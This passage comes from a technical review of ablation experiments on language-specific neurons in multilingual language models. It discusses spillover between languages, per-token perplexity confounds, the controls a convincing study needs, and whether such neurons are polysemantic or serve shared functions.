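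The same problem affects the grades for the base model's written answers. On a scale that begins at 1, Vietnamese answers started at 1.9 and English answers at 3.2. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese grade by 0.2 and the English grade by 1.1. The Vietnamese answers were already too poor to show much damage, so the larger drop in English doesn't show that these neurons matter more for English.

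Le and Li also used a different test for each language. They tested English with MMLU and Chinese with C-Eval, both made up of exam questions, but tested Vietnamese with Belebele, which asks questions about a passage. If ablation made the model worse at following long passages in every language, only the Vietnamese score would drop, and the neurons would look specific to Vietnamese.

Belebele has the same 900 questions in every language, so it can compare languages more fairly. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used it to test Llama-3.1-8B in all seven languages the paper studied. Replacing the activations of LAPE neurons with their averages from other languages lowered accuracy by 2.75 points in the target language and 0.07 points in the others. Doing the same to the distribution-aware neurons lowered accuracy in the target language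 by 4.94 points, or 22% of the model's advantage over guessing, while average accuracy in the other languages did not fall.

Gains cancel losses in these averages. Ablating the LAPE neurons changed 409 answers in other languages from right to wrong and 381 from wrong to right. Counting changes in both directions, the ablation affected about 2% of answers in the other languages and 10% in the target language. The spillover ratio is therefore about 0.2, compared with 0.03 for the net loss in accuracy. Some answers would probably change after any small disturbance, and this test had no random control to show how many.

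### Comparing perplexity across languages

Perplexity has no guessing level, but it isn't comparable across languages, because it is averaged per token and the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Suppose a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in Hindi, and ablation lowers its total log probability by 30 in both languages. The drop per token is 1.5 in English and 0.5 in Hindi, so perplexity is multiplied by 4.5 in English and only 1.6 in Hindi, although both sentences became less likely by the same factor.

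*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested this problem with 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. Perplexity was usually lower when text was split into more tokens (rank correlation −0.93), which made that text appear easier to predict. The paper recommends comparing languages by the total negative log-likelihood of each sentence, which had no significant correlation with the number of tokens, characters or bytes when measured on translations of the same text. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025), however, argues that perplexities aren't straightforward to compare even on translated texts.

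The number of tokens cancels out of a spillover ratio based on negative log-likelihood, because both losses in the ratio come from the same text. Token counts still affect comparisons along a row of an impact matrix, where a language split into many tokens can appear undamaged. They also affect selectivity scores that add up losses across languages.

### Controls for a convincing study

No study discussed so far combines all the controls needed to separate the effect of a language's neurons from the effect of the method. Several have used one or two of them. A convincing study would include at least these four:

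- Random neurons from the same layers. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* found that ablating even random units was costly in late layers, so random neurons drawn from the whole network would be too weak a comparison for a set concentrated near the output. Ideally, the control would also match how far each activation moves, as the distribution-aware study did.
- Several doses. The sets should be nested, so that each larger set contains the smaller ones, and the study should report the losses in every language at each size. A random set should grow alongside them. This would show whether spillover is present from the start or appears only when the researcher adds weaker candidates.
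- Several replacement values. Zero, the average on the test language, the average on other languages and Li and Janson's least harmful constant would together give a range. Damage that remains under the least harmful constant is the best evidence that the model needed the information. Damage that appears only with another language's average is better evidence of a false signal.
- Comparison at equal overall damage. In the base model, CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowered the three accuracies by 32 points in total, while the same number of random neurons lowered them by 4. The random set was too weak to show which languages suffer most when the model is badly damaged. Researchers should enlarge it until it also costs 32 points. If Vietnamese then loses about 15 of them, the model's Vietnamese is simply fragile, and the CRANE neurons have no special connection with it.

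## What do the side effects reveal about how mixed the neurons are?

If ablating a model's French neurons damages its Spanish, single neurons may mix the two languages, but at least three other explanations fit the same damage, and an impact matrix can't distinguish among them. There is good evidence that models contain many neurons that every language needs, and that selection methods often put neurons in sets where they don't belong. There is much less evidence that single language-specific neurons do unrelated jobs in different languages, although several authors invoke this idea.

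### Four explanations of spillover

A set of neurons can be mixed even if each neuron in it matters for only one language. The selection method might mislabel some neurons, so that the "French" set contains some that matter only for French and others that matter only for Spanish. In that case, switching off a set chosen by a stricter method should avoid most of the damage to Spanish but still cause most of the damage to French.

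The neurons may instead be polysemantic, meaning that each does several unrelated jobs. One neuron might help with verb endings in French and place names in Spanish. A stricter method of selecting neurons wouldn't help much, because ablating this neuron would disrupt both jobs at once. If the neurons are polysemantic, the words that become harder to predict should have little in common across the two languages.

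A neuron might also have one function that serves both languages, such as recognising the word *de*, which means "of" in French and Spanish. Spillover should then be greater between more similar languages, and the model should get worse at the same kinds of words in each.

Finally, later layers may fail because their input has become abnormal, even if the ablated neurons have nothing to do with Spanish. This is one form of what Li and Janson call spoofing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model, so setting neurons to zero doesn't avoid the problem.

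| Explanation | Ablating one neuron | Words that get worse | Using a less harmful replacement value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set | Harms one language | Depends on the neurons | Spillover remains |
| Polysemantic neurons | Harms both languages | Unrelated across languages | Spillover remains |
| Shared function | Harms both languages | Similar across languages | Spillover remains |
| Abnormal input | Usually harms neither much | No clear pattern | Spillover mostly disappears |

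All four could be true of different neurons in the same set.

### A toy case

Suppose a selection method labels the same 100 neurons as both French and Spanish. In one model, 50 of them affect only French and the other 50 affect only Spanish, and switching off any one raises its language's negative log-likelihood by 0.02. In another model, all 100 affect both languages, and switching off any one raises the negative log-likelihood of each language by 0.01.

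| Neurons ablated | 50 French-only and 50 Spanish-only | 100 that serve both |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | French 1.00, Spanish 1.00 | French 1.00, Spanish 1.00 |
| 50 at random | About 0.50 in each | 0.50 in each |
| The 50 that matter most to French | French 1.00, Spanish 0 | 0.50 in each |
| One | 0.02 in one language, 0 in the other | 0.01 in each |

Ablating the whole set produces identical impact matrices for the two models. Ablating a random half barely helps to tell them apart. A random 50 neurons from the first model include about 25 of each kind, so both languages lose about 0.50, as they do in the second model. The only difference is that, in the first model, ablating a half with a few extra French neurons hurts French slightly more and Spanish slightly less, typically by about 0.05.

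To tell the models apart, a researcher has to split the set by what each neuron does. One way is to use one sample of text to estimate each neuron's effect on both languages, group the neurons by those estimates, and then test the effect of ablating each group on fresh text. If the same text were used for both steps, chance differences in the estimates could make neurons that serve both languages look like specialists.

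Measuring activations is an easier way to tell the two toy models apart. French text should activate only half of the neurons in the first model but all of them in the second. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar problem with athletes. Several neurons together may identify athletes because each one contributes to a single combined signal, or because each responds to a different sport, in which case only one is active for any given athlete.

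This check has limits, because a neuron can be active on a language even when the model's performance in that language doesn't depend on it. The 25% overlap that Tang and colleagues found between Chinese and Japanese neurons therefore shows that some neurons are active on both languages, but not that performance in both depends on them. Le and Li's description of their neurons as selective but not exclusive also fits several of the explanations.

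Splitting the set can't distinguish polysemantic neurons from neurons with a shared function, since ablating either kind alone harms both languages. Telling them apart requires checking which words the model predicts less well. The toy case also assumes that the losses from ablating each neuron add up. If neurons can compensate for each other, ablating them one at a time might have no effect even when ablating them all does great harm.

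### Ablating single neurons

Single-neuron experiments work best in small models. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed a French neuron in their smallest model, which has about 12,000 feed-forward neurons, negative log-likelihood rose by 8% on French text and hardly changed on other text. In a model with about 524,000 neurons, ablating one neuron raised negative log-likelihood on French text by only 0.2%. Any effect on other text in a model of that size would probably be too small to measure reliably, so researchers would have to ablate small groups of neurons.

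Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a German neuron in a model of the smallest size. Fixing it at its average value on English text raised negative log-likelihood on German text by more than 10%. They then separated the neuron's direct effect on the output from its effect through later layers:

1. Run the model normally and record what the later layers compute.
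2. Ablate the German neuron, but put the recorded values back into the later layers. Any damage that remains is the direct effect.
3. For the effect through later layers, do the reverse: keep the German neuron intact and give the later layers the values they compute when it is ablated.

The German neuron has two large effects. It directly raises the scores of common German tokens, and some later neurons that recognise common German token sequences are active only when it is. Quirke and colleagues tested 189 three-token sequences, chosen because they depended on this neuron. Ablating it more than doubled the negative log-likelihood of these sequences, almost entirely through later layers.

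The same procedure could help explain spillover. If restoring the later layers repaired the damage to Spanish, that damage must have passed through them. This wouldn't prove that those layers had received abnormal input, because Spanish might normally depend on a signal from the ablated neurons. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher would also need to compare different replacement values for the ablated neurons.

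Quirke and colleagues also found that a neuron can detect a language without being important for it. At some point in training, 229 neurons could accurately distinguish German from English, but ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on either language. Even the important German neuron detected German well long before the model depended on it. A method that selects neurons by activity can therefore include many whose ablation has little effect.

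### Neurons active in several languages

Zhang and colleagues classify neurons as language-specific, language-related or general. To test what happens when the ablated set includes shared neurons, they used two 7-billion-parameter models trained to solve math problems in ten languages. They ablated a language's specific neurons, then its specific and related neurons together, then all three kinds. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number and was in the right language.

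Ablating the specific and related neurons together hurt performance in the target language more than ablating only the specific ones. Zhang and colleagues report no significant effect on other languages, even though every related neuron is, by definition, often active in at least one of them. They suggest that a language's related neurons are spread fairly evenly across many other languages.

Neurons that serve two languages could cause little visible spillover, because switching off one language's neurons might remove too few from any other language to do much harm. In one of the models, a non-English language has on average 613 specific neurons and 2,006 related ones. As a rough estimate, if each related neuron is shared with just one of the nine other languages, and the sharing is even, each of those languages loses about 220 neurons, or 9% of its own set, which it might cope with. If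 each is shared with four others, each language loses about a third of its set.

With only 250 problems per language, however, the test isn't very sensitive. The ablations are also cumulative, so they don't show what the related neurons do on their own. English is an exception, since ablating its specific and related neurons hardly affected English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that nearly every other language shares the neurons English depends on, so their method classifies those neurons as general.

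Armstrong and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a neuron can be active in several languages without mattering to all of them. A neuron with no preference among English, Spanish, Chinese and code would have 25% of its activity in each. They ablated four sets of neurons, each 2% of a model's total, which together make up nearly 8%. But in each of the three models, at most 1.14% of all neurons had more than 60% of their activity in one kind of text. So roughly nine in ten of the selected neurons had at least 40% of their activity in the other three kinds.

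Despite this mixed activity, the damage was highly selective. Relative to random ablation, negative log-likelihood on the target text rose by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 in the three models. On the other texts, the average changes were −0.012, −0.060 and +0.006. Much of the neurons' activity on these other texts must be unimportant for predicting them, or easy for the rest of the model to replace.

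Armstrong and colleagues also report that the sets barely overlap, but this follows largely from how they chose the neurons. A neuron with more than half of its activity in Spanish can't also have more than half in Chinese. Two random sets of this size would overlap more than these do.

The experiment doesn't include a pair of languages as close as French and Spanish, where mixing is most likely. Testing only the prediction of ordinary text can also miss neurons' other functions. For example, the code neurons hardly matter for predicting English text, but the models need them for English mathematics problems.

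Neurons seem to mix academic subjects much more than languages. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the analysis with four groups of subjects in English, none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had more than 60% of its activity in one group. A simple classifier could still identify the subject from the activations more than 85% of the time, so the information was spread over many neurons. They attribute the difference to vocabulary, since different languages mostly use different tokens, while biology and physics questions share many of theirs. If that's right, neurons should mix French and Spanish more than Spanish and Chinese.

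### Separating culture from language

In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke split a set of neurons and ablated its parts separately, as the toy case suggests. They selected language neurons with LAPE on Wikipedia articles, then applied the same entropy method to texts representing six cultures. They then subtracted each culture's associated language neurons from its culture neurons and called the rest "pure" culture neurons.

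On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure, meaning that LAPE didn't also assign them to the associated language. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating only the pure neurons raised perplexity by about 76.3% as much as ablating all the culture neurons. If the effects added up, each pure neuron would contribute about two and a half times as much to the rise as each neuron with both labels. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on the neurons with both labels.

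But a pure culture neuron could still be a language neuron that fell just outside LAPE's cut-off and so was not subtracted. At least some of the German culture text is in German, including a statement that family is important in one's life, so a neuron that responds to German words could look like a German culture neuron. The subtraction also removes only the associated language's neurons from each culture set, so a neuron labelled German could remain in the Danish culture set.

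A better test would use English text about Danish culture, where neurons that track culture should matter, and Danish text about subjects unrelated to Denmark, where neurons that track language should matter.

Namazifard and Galke also found no culture neuron shared by all six cultures, which they take as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. Their selection method makes this result almost inevitable, because it discards neurons that are equally active on all six cultures' texts.

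### Functions that many languages need

To find functions that languages share, researchers have to look at the neurons that LAPE discards. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this in 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It uses a version of PLND, which tests whether a neuron matters to every text sampled in a language. A neuron counts as "shared" if it passes in all six languages studied (English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German).

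Ablating the shared neurons raised perplexity sharply, while ablating equal numbers of random neurons hardly changed it. To compare shared neurons with the rest of a language's set, Chen and colleagues divided the rise in perplexity from each group by its number of neurons:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{\Delta\text{PPL}_{\text{shared}} / N_{\text{shared}}}{\Delta\text{PPL}_{\text{exclusive}} / N_{\text{exclusive}}}$$

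A value above 1 means that switching off shared neurons does more damage per neuron. Both this ratio and the relative number of shared neurons tended to rise with each model generation, along with the models' multilingual ability. *Sharing Matters* (2024) likewise found that accuracy fell more after zeroing neurons shared by all the tested languages than after zeroing specific or partly shared ones.

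Polysemanticity probably doesn't explain why the shared neurons matter to every language. To count as shared, a neuron has to matter for every sampled sentence in six very different languages. One general function seems much more likely to meet this requirement than six unrelated ones.

Chen and colleagues count a language's neurons as "exclusive" unless all six languages share them, so an exclusive neuron can still be important to several languages. For example, a neuron important to French, German and English but not Thai would count as exclusive to each of the three. Ablating French's exclusive neurons could therefore damage German even if the method worked perfectly.

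*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence of a shared function, because it starts with one skill. The researchers used English prompts to find 3,000 neurons tied to one type of factual relation, such as the link between a country and its capital. They switched off those neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model and asked about the same relation in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. Accuracy fell in nearly all the languages. The Chinese and Japanese results are harder to interpret because the model was already weak in those languages.

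Neurons like these could also explain some of the damage that Zhao and colleagues' middle-layer ablations did to English. A set of Spanish neurons that includes them appears to mix Spanish with English, even if each neuron has only one function.

### Removing a shared core

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed individual weights instead of neurons. They further trained copies of six models on novels in English, Chinese or French. They then scored each weight by multiplying its size by the total size of its gradients, which measure how strongly small changes to the weight affect the model's errors.

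The "core" is the 1% of weights with the highest scores summed over the three languages. To find language-specific weights, they ranked all the weights for each language and calculated

$$S_A = P_A - \max(P_B, P_C)$$

where $P_A$ is a weight's percentile in language $A$. They then zeroed the 1% of weights with the highest $S_A$.

Removing the core raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on English Wikipedia text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 150,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 150,000, so the damaged model must have been assigning high probability to wrong tokens. Losing a function needed by every language can't fully explain that, so some of the damage probably came from abnormal input to later layers.

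Removing language-specific weights did much less general harm. Cui and colleagues tested how selective the removal was mainly by using the models' internal vectors to predict the brain activity of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. In the model they use as an example, removing the weights for one language weakened predictions most for native speakers of that language. Removing English weights also affected predictions for French speakers more than for Chinese speakers, and removing French weights affected predictions for English speakers more than for Chinese speakers.

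The English and French effects can't come from zeroing the same weights. If a weight has a positive score for English, its percentile is higher in English than in French, so its French score must be negative. But Cui and colleagues find that English and French weights are in similar places in the attention matrices. Two languages could therefore use different weights in the same row or column, and removing the whole row or column, as a PLND ablation does, would damage both.

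Cui and colleagues acknowledge that removing the core may have corrupted the model's representations so badly that the result is weak evidence about particular functions. They propose removing different amounts, and comparing sets that do equal damage to the model overall. They also caution that the "core" may not be a single process common to all languages, and that other languages may also use the "language-specific" weights. The study covers three languages and tests brain predictions with one story. The English weights came from training on *Jane Eyre* and *Pride and Prejudice*, so they could partly reflect the style of nineteenth-century novels.

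### Do sparse-autoencoder features cause less spillover?

If polysemantic neurons cause spillover, ablating features from sparse autoencoders should cause less, because these autoencoders are designed to separate unrelated concepts. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) removed the two features most specific to a language from one layer at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models. Negative log-likelihood rose much more in the target language than in the others. Removing French features from the smaller Gemma model hardly affected Japanese at any layer, but made Spanish noticeably worse at some. In six layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. This overlap looks more like a shared function than polysemanticity, although the autoencoder may also have failed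 to separate two functions. The results show that features can be selective, but not that ablating them causes less spillover than ablating neurons. Deng and colleagues didn't ablate neurons in the same models for comparison, and removing two features from one layer is a very different intervention from zeroing hundreds of neurons throughout a network.

### Has anyone shown polysemantic language neurons?

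Deng and colleagues cite polysemantic neurons as a reason to distrust neuron-based methods, and Saha and colleagues make a similar argument for editing features. Gurgurov and colleagues use polysemantic neurons to explain why Hindi and Urdu improved after almost any amplification. None of them traces a side effect to a particular language-specific neuron with two unrelated functions. Xie and colleagues tried to exclude neurons shared with English, but they zeroed the English neurons at the same time, so their experiment doesn't provide this evidence either.

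The best example of such a neuron comes from Gurnee and colleagues. The early-layer neuron that was active on "prime factors" and "International Coven" was also active on German words beginning with "Schönhe". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, these words accounted for 16 of its 20 strongest activations. Anyone looking only at those 20 might have called it a German neuron. It responds to unrelated things in two languages, but the evidence covers only its activity and comes from a very small model.

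Gurnee and colleagues also found signs that the first quarter of a model's layers packs features into overlapping combinations of neurons much more than later layers do. If this holds in larger models, the many language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2's first two layers are more likely to be polysemantic than those near the output of Llama-3.1.

Quirke and colleagues describe the typical transformer neuron as polysemantic, but language-specific neurons aren't typical. A neuron active enough to pass LAPE's filter probably responds to something general about the language, so it could be less mixed than the average neuron, though it could still have a second, rarely used function.

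*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses a better kind of test, with two meanings of one word instead of two languages. It compares neurons in GPT-2 that distinguish between the meanings with an equal number of "sense-blind" neurons that don't. Across 53 words, ablating the neurons for one meaning raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating the sense-blind neurons changed perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17, respectively. For "match", ablating sense-blind neurons damaged both meanings equally.

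A neuron that responds to "match" in all its senses isn't necessarily polysemantic, because it may be responding to the word itself. Likewise, a neuron that is active on *de* in both French and Spanish may be responding to the shared spelling. Researchers could check by ablating small groups of neurons and comparing the damage to words that the two languages spell alike with the damage to other words. Damage mainly to the words spelled alike would point to a shared function. Damage to unrelated words would be better evidence of polysemantic neurons, provided it persisted when the neurons' activations were replaced with several different values. The contrast may be harder to see in large models. Ablating sense-selective neurons changed the output three to five times as much as ablating comparison groups in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models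 with 12 to 13 billion.
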